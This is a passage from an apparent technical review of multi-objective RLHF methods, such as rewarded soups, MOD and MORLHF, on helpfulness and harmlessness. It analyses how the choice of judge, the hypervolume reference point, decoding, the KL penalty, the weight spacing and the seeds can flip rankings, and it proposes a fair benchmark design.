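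The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. For personalized soups, Jang and colleagues trained one expert per preference with PPO and merged the experts that matched the user's choices. The multi-objective baseline, which is closer to MAESTRO than to MORLHF, was a single model given the three preferences in its prompt and trained on the average of the three rewards.

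The test used 50 prompts with all eight combinations, or 400 cases for each pair of methods. GPT-4 and a group of 24 crowdworkers separately judged the responses on each preference. A method won a case if it won on more preferences than it lost, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Win rate | GPT-4 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soups, average against five other methods | 55.2% | 55.3% |
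| Prompted multi-objective model, average against five other methods | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized soups directly against the prompted model | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The average for personalized soups hardly changed with the judge. The human raters simply liked the prompted multi-objective model more than GPT-4 did.

These margins are small for the size of the test. Even if all 400 cases were decided and independent, the standard error of a win rate would be 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4's 53.0% is not distinguishable from an even split. The human result is somewhat stronger, with the prompted model ahead by between about 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors. The range depends on the number of decided cases, which must be at least 153 to produce a rate of 43.8% (43.79% before rounding) and is at most 400 if the raters judged each case once. The real uncertainty is larger because each prompt appears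 eight times.

GPT-4's choices also trained the reward models, so the win rates it judged still have the problem of training and scoring with the same judge, though indirectly. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Both methods had these advantages but may not have gained equally from them.

The winner also changed when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was better in general, without mentioning the user's preferences. Ordinary single-reward RLHF then came first, while personalized soups and the prompted model were about level with the original Tulu-7B.

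Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare RS and MORLHF on safety data, and MORLHF came out ahead. No human raters checked the result. If human raters favor joint training on safety data as they did on style, MORLHF's real lead would be larger than the GPT-4 comparison showed, but a preference about tone is weak evidence of how people would judge a refusal.

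## How test design changes the ranking

In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, changing the judge reversed a ranking even though the responses stayed the same. The formula that combines scores into a single number can also reverse a ranking, as can the way researchers decode, tune and repeat their runs.

### The reference point

Suppose method A produces two models that score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and method B produces one that scores (6, 6). The reference point determines which method has the larger hypervolume.

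| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17 | 36 |
| (−3, −3) | 80 | 81 |
| (−10, −10) | 297 | 256 |

Lowering the reference point from (0, 0) by r on both axes adds r² + 18r to A's area and r² + 12r to B's. The 18 and the 12 are the sums of each method's best scores on the two objectives (9 + 9 and 6 + 6). A distant reference point therefore makes hypervolume depend mostly on the best score for each objective and only slightly on how good the compromises between them are.

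The choice of reference point affects the comparison between RS and MOD less, because both use the same experts. With two objectives, if no mixture beats an expert on the expert's own objective, lowering the reference point adds the same area for both methods. Their order stays the same, although the percentage gap shrinks. MORLHF trains its own models for the ends of the curve, so its rank against the other two can change.

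Kong and colleagues put the reference point at −0.1 on their pooled 0-to-1 scale. Lee and colleagues keep the raw scores and put it 10% of the range below the lowest score of any method. Both rules pick the same point on different scales, and that point depends on the worst run in the whole comparison.

With only A and B in the test, the rule puts the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), and B leads by 34 to 13. Adding a third method with one failed run at (−3, −3) moves the reference point to (−4.2, −4.2), and A then leads by 110 to 104, although neither A nor B has changed.

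Pooled ranges can also reverse a ranking by linear utility. Suppose method P scores (8, 2) and method Q scores (5, 4), and scores across all methods range from 0 to 10 on the first objective and from 0 to 5 on the second. After rescaling both objectives to a 0–1 scale, equal weights give P a utility of 0.60 and Q 0.65. If a run of another method then scores −10 on the second objective, the utilities become 0.80 for P and 0.72 for Q.

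A high reference point can also give zero hypervolume to a model that leads on one objective. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, measures hypervolume from the base model's scores. The model with the best score for legible text gets a hypervolume of 0.00 because its image quality and aesthetics scores are slightly below the base model's.

### Requested weights and merging proportions

Researchers usually run RS with the user's w as the merging proportions, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can be suboptimal. Kong and colleagues tried to measure how much performance this loses by comparing the merge at w with the best merge for each prompt. The table shows the weighting with the largest gain in each task.

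| Task | Weighting | Utility at w | Utility with the best proportions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | helpfulness 0.4, safety 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.668 | 13.1% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness 0.6, humor 0.4 | 0.553 | 0.660 | 19.3% |
| Summaries | quality 0.4, faithfulness 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.749 | 24.7% |

They write that using w directly leaves up to 24.7% of attainable utility unused. But that figure is the gain divided by the utility at w. The loss is about 20% of the attainable utility, which is 0.749.

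The mismatch between w and the merging proportions explains only part of this loss. When all the weight is on one objective, there is nothing to balance, so the right merge should be the expert for that objective. But on summaries, choosing the proportions separately for each prompt still raised utility by 19.0% for the OpenAssistant score alone, 9.1% for faithfulness alone and 4.4% for quality alone. Another expert may answer a particular prompt better, or may only score higher because of a scoring error. RS can't achieve either kind of gain because it uses one fixed merge per user.

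A cleaner test would choose one set of proportions for each w on validation prompts and use it for every test prompt. Rame and colleagues allow for this in their description of RS. The gain would be at most what Kong and colleagues found, and probably much smaller.

The mismatch can change a ranking when the test allows only some methods to be corrected for it. For each w, Kong and colleagues select from their own method's stored gating networks (a population of 20 for two objectives or 40 for three), but they score RS and MOD on whatever model w produces.

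Suppose a method produces a model scoring (0.3, 0.9) at w₁ = 0.5 and one scoring (0.7, 0.7) at w₁ = 0.7. For a user who wants an even balance, the w₁ = 0.5 model has a utility of 0.60 and loses to a rival that scores (0.65, 0.65). If the method can return any stored model, it can return the second one, which has a utility of 0.70 and beats the rival. A developer could also select from 11 RS merges, so a fair comparison would allow selection for every method.

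### Greedy decoding and sampling

Kong and colleagues always take the most probable token, and Shi and colleagues do the same with MOD. But PPO trains a model on responses it samples. This training can improve the sampled responses a great deal without changing the most probable one, or the reverse.

The hacking request shows how this can change a ranking. Kong and colleagues' scores, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, give a utility of about 0.55 to both the operational advice and the bare refusal, and about 0.70 to the refusal that points to legitimate resources. Suppose method P gives the advice 32% of the time, the bare refusal 32% and the refusal with resources 36%. Method Q gives the advice 51% of the time and the refusal with resources 49%.

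| Method | Utility with greedy decoding | Average utility with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Greedy decoding always returns P's constructive answer and never returns Q's, even though Q is more likely to produce one. (The example treats each answer as a single choice. A real model makes a choice at every token.)

Greedy decoding also limits what we can learn from repeated generation. If Kong and colleagues' three RS runs shared the same experts, their results should be nearly identical, because the settings turn sampling off.

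### Distance from the reference model

Each method trades reward against distance from the reference model, but most plots show only the reward. In the earlier example with three possible responses and β = 1, each expert has a KL divergence of about 0.21 from the reference model, while the equal mixture of the two has 0.03. The mixture could move much further before it was as far from the reference model as either expert.

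A perfect MORLHF run with the same β would also stop at 0.03. In practice, the PPO software may adjust the penalty during training, lowering it when the model is closer to the reference than a set target and raising it when the model is further away. Lee and colleagues use such an adaptive controller, and Kong and colleagues list an initial KL coefficient and a target, which suggests they do too.

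If the controller let the equal-weight MORLHF model move as far as the experts did, to 0.21, its average weighted reward would be 1.33, compared with 1.23 for MOD. MORLHF would appear better only because its penalty was looser. MOD could produce the same model by multiplying the log-ratios between its mixture and the reference model by about 2.7.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that the penalty affects real fronts. They reduced MAESTRO's KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 on HH-RLHF and to 0.067 on BeaverTails, and raised the KL target in proportion. The fronts improved, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the larger KL allowance may explain part of the gain.

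Plotting reward against KL divergence would help show whether a method scores higher because it is better or because its KL penalty is looser. Shi and colleagues couldn't do this for MOD, but it would be possible with a version that samples its tokens. Dividing MOD's product for each token by the sum of these products over the vocabulary gives the token's probability, and one extra pass through the reference model gives the reference probability to compare it with.

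### The number and spacing of weightings

Evenly spaced weightings don't produce evenly spaced models. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result showing this for weighted sums in general. The uneven spacing can put a method at a disadvantage even when it does exactly what the user asked.

Suppose the true front is a line that bulges slightly outward, made up of the points

(t + 0.2t(1 − t), 1 − t + 0.2t(1 − t))

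for t from 0 to 1. Its midpoint is (0.55, 0.55). Method A always finds the point with the highest weighted sum. For w₁ of 0.4 or less that point is (0, 1), and for w₁ of 0.6 or more it is (1, 0). Ten of the usual 11 weightings therefore return one of the two end models.

Method B has half the bulge of method A (0.1 instead of 0.2), but its models spread out evenly as w changes. With (0, 0) as the reference point, A has a hypervolume of 0.30 and B has 0.48, although A has the higher linear utility at every mixed weighting. If the researcher instead spaces A's 11 weightings evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, A's hypervolume rises to 0.52, even though neither method has changed.

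The range of weights tested matters as well as their spacing. Shi and colleagues tried weights outside the usual range on the safety data, as high as 5 for helpfulness and as low as −4 for harmlessness. MOD still wrote readable text, and its harmlessness score fell as intended, from −8.26 with helpfulness alone to −14.88, while RS repeated a single word. Few legitimate users would want a negative weight on harmlessness, but Bone Soups relies on negative merging coefficients at the ends of its curve, so how far a merge can extrapolate affects rankings.

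### Repeated runs and tuning

The methods that most need repeated runs also take the most compute to repeat. In Lee and colleagues' tests, five repeats of an 11-point MORLHF curve would take about 510 GPU-hours, compared with 93 for five pairs of RS experts. Their five-seed tables omit MORLHF.

A failed run also affects the methods differently. If 5% of PPO runs go wrong, an 11-run MORLHF curve has a 43% chance of containing at least one bad model, while a pair of experts has a 10% chance. Across the 53 MORLHF runs in Kong and colleagues' three tasks, the chance is 93%. But a bad expert spoils every RS and MOD mixture that uses it. Researchers would probably notice that and retrain the expert, while a single bad MORLHF run can easily end up in the published average.

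Using the same settings for MORLHF and the experts, as Shi et al. and Kong et al. do, can also be unfair to MORLHF. When helpfulness and harmlessness scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.65, the standard deviation of their equal-weight average is only 0.42 times that of either score. MORLHF then has a much weaker signal to learn from, with the same KL penalty and number of steps.

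A setting tuned on one pair of objectives may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed ways of choosing w while training a single prompt-conditioned model. The one that concentrated on balanced weights gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness and the worst for humor and helpfulness.

Baselines can also fail in a new setting. MO-ODPO, another method that puts w in the prompt, produced a wide front in its original tests, which trained all the parameters of a larger model. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B and searched over learning rates and other settings, but its models stayed bunched together. They attribute this to their setting rather than the method, a caution few papers apply to their baselines.

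Training MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates each is a good example of fairer tuning. The fronts moved with the learning rate, but MAESTRO stayed ahead at all three. RS and MORLHF were not checked this way.

### When MORLHF is an upper bound

If MORLHF could reach the merged model, the best model it could reach would score at least as high as the merge on the penalized objective. In that case, a MORLHF model that scores lower is poorly optimized.

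This argument covers only the objective that MORLHF optimizes. It doesn't cover hypervolume, Tchebyshev distance or raw reward without the penalty.

Adapters weaken the argument further. A rank-64 adapter can change a weight matrix along at most 64 independent directions, but the sum of two such adapters can have rank 128, so no single MORLHF adapter of rank 64 may be able to represent an RS merge. MOD combines the outputs of several networks, and a single network may not be able to reproduce the result. These differences may be small in practice, but they mean that the bound is not exact even with perfect training.

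Lee and colleagues describe MORLHF as an oracle "in ideal settings". Two checks would show how close a MORLHF baseline is to those settings and whether it can be treated as an upper bound. First, the model trained with all the weight on one objective should match the expert for that objective, which the safety run on BeaverTails failed to do. Second, at mixed weightings, researchers can compare the RS merge with MORLHF on the penalized objective. If the merge scores higher, they can start a new MORLHF run from it.

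### What each method costs

Lee and colleagues give training costs for one task on A100 GPUs, and Kong and colleagues for three tasks on the newer B200.

| Training cost in GPU-hours | RS | MOD | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (Lee and colleagues) | 18.53 | – | 101.94 |
| BeaverTails (Kong and colleagues) | 25 | 25 | 115 |
| Summaries (Kong and colleagues) | 50 | 50 | 320 |
| HH-RLHF (Kong and colleagues) | 77 | 77 | 509 |
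| Total for the three tasks (Kong and colleagues) | 152 | 152 | 944 |

Nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the number of runs. In Lee and colleagues' test, one run takes about 9.27 GPU-hours for either method, but MORLHF needs 11 runs and RS needs two. In Kong and colleagues' tests, MORLHF needs 53 runs and the experts need eight. MORLHF uses far more GPU-hours only when users can choose from many balances. At Lee and colleagues' rate, a service that offers only three balances would use about 28 GPU-hours for MORLHF, compared with 19 for the two experts.

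Newer methods also differ in how much compute they need. MAESTRO trains one model for all weightings in 8.95 GPU-hours. Evolutionary Soups needs the same experts as RS plus 350 GPU-hours of search, for a total of 502 GPU-hours over the three tasks. A developer could use the compute for 11 MORLHF runs to train five pairs of RS experts and keep the best pair. Neither paper compares the methods at equal training compute, and RS might rank higher in such a comparison.

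MOD takes more compute to run because it needs extra passes for each token. With divergences other than the usual KL, Shi and colleagues' rule also needs another pass to get the reference model's probabilities.

MORLHF can make up for its extra training fairly quickly because it uses less compute than MOD during generation. In Lee and colleagues' test, 11 MORLHF runs took 83 GPU-hours more than training two experts. If a second pass takes as much compute as the first, MOD with two experts will have used those 83 hours in extra passes once the service has done 83 GPU-hours of single-model generation, about three and a half days on one GPU. RS avoids both the extra training and the second pass.

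Storing the experts as adapters takes little extra memory. Kong and colleagues put the Llama 2 7B base model at 14 GB and each adapter at 0.19 GB, so the base model and three adapters fit in about 14.6 GB. Three full copies of the model would take 42 GB.

Long conversations need additional memory because a model stores intermediate results for each token it has read. For Llama 2 7B at this precision, these results take up about 0.5 GB per 1,000 tokens. MOD needs a separate store for each expert, so the second expert's store soon takes up more memory than its adapter.

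MOD has one advantage for a service with many users. It can process requests with different preference weights together, because it applies those weights only when combining the experts' probabilities. An RS model merged into the base weights serves only one balance of preferences at a time.

### Other base models and other testers

All the comparisons of RS, MOD and MORLHF covered so far come from groups proposing their own methods, and most use 7-billion-parameter models. The tests with larger models lack important baselines. Shi and colleagues used two 13-billion-parameter experts but did not compare MOD with RS or MORLHF, and Lin and colleagues guided a 65-billion-parameter model with small experts but did not run RS at that size.

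Kong and colleagues used a newer base model, Qwen2-7B, only to compare variants of Evolutionary Soups, but even there the order of two variants changed. One used a different rule for selecting gating networks during evolution. The other used a single set of merging coefficients for all layers, which makes it closer to RS.

| BeaverTails score | Different selection rule | One set of coefficients for all layers |
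|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, Llama 2 7B | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| Linear utility, Qwen2-7B | 0.802 | 0.804 |
| Hypervolume, Llama 2 7B | 0.786 | 0.654 |
| Hypervolume, Qwen2-7B | 0.879 | 0.871 |

The reversal in linear utility is tiny and comes from single runs. The change in the hypervolume gap, from 0.132 to 0.008, is harder to dismiss. Using the same coefficients in every layer looks like a serious handicap on Llama 2 but hardly matters on Qwen2. If the same holds for ordinary merging, RS could rank higher on newer models than it does on Llama 2.

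### A specification for a fair test

A fair comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness is feasible. The design below takes 25 training runs per base model, or about 232 GPU-hours at Lee and colleagues' rate, not counting tuning.

1. **Training runs.** Train five pairs of experts from one reference model, each with a different seed, and use the same pairs for RS and MOD. Train MORLHF five times at each of w₁ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and use the experts as its end models. Score all three methods at these five weightings.
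2. **Reward scale.** Before any training, rescale both rewards so that they vary equally across the reference model's responses.
3. **Tuning.** Give each method the same number of GPU-hours for tuning, including its KL coefficient and training length. Decide in advance when a run counts as failed, and apply the same rule to experts and MORLHF models.
4. **Choice of model.** Score each method once with the model it produces for w, and once with the best of its stored models for that w, chosen on validation prompts.
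5. **Decoding and distance.** Use both greedy decoding and sampling, with the same length limit for all methods. Measure the KL divergence of each sampled model, and compare rewards at equal divergence as well as at equal w.
6. **Scores.** Set the ranges from the experts' scores alone. Place the reference point slightly below each expert's score on the other expert's objective, and check whether a lower point changes the order. Publish the average scores for every weighting and seed so that others can recalculate the results.
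7. **Judges.** Add held-out reward models and human raters, and count how often each model refuses harmless requests that sound risky.
8. **Serving cost.** Report tokens per second and peak memory for a stated number of simultaneous users.
9. **Replication.** Repeat the test on a newer model family and on a model well above 7 billion parameters, preferably with a team that has no method of its own in the comparison.
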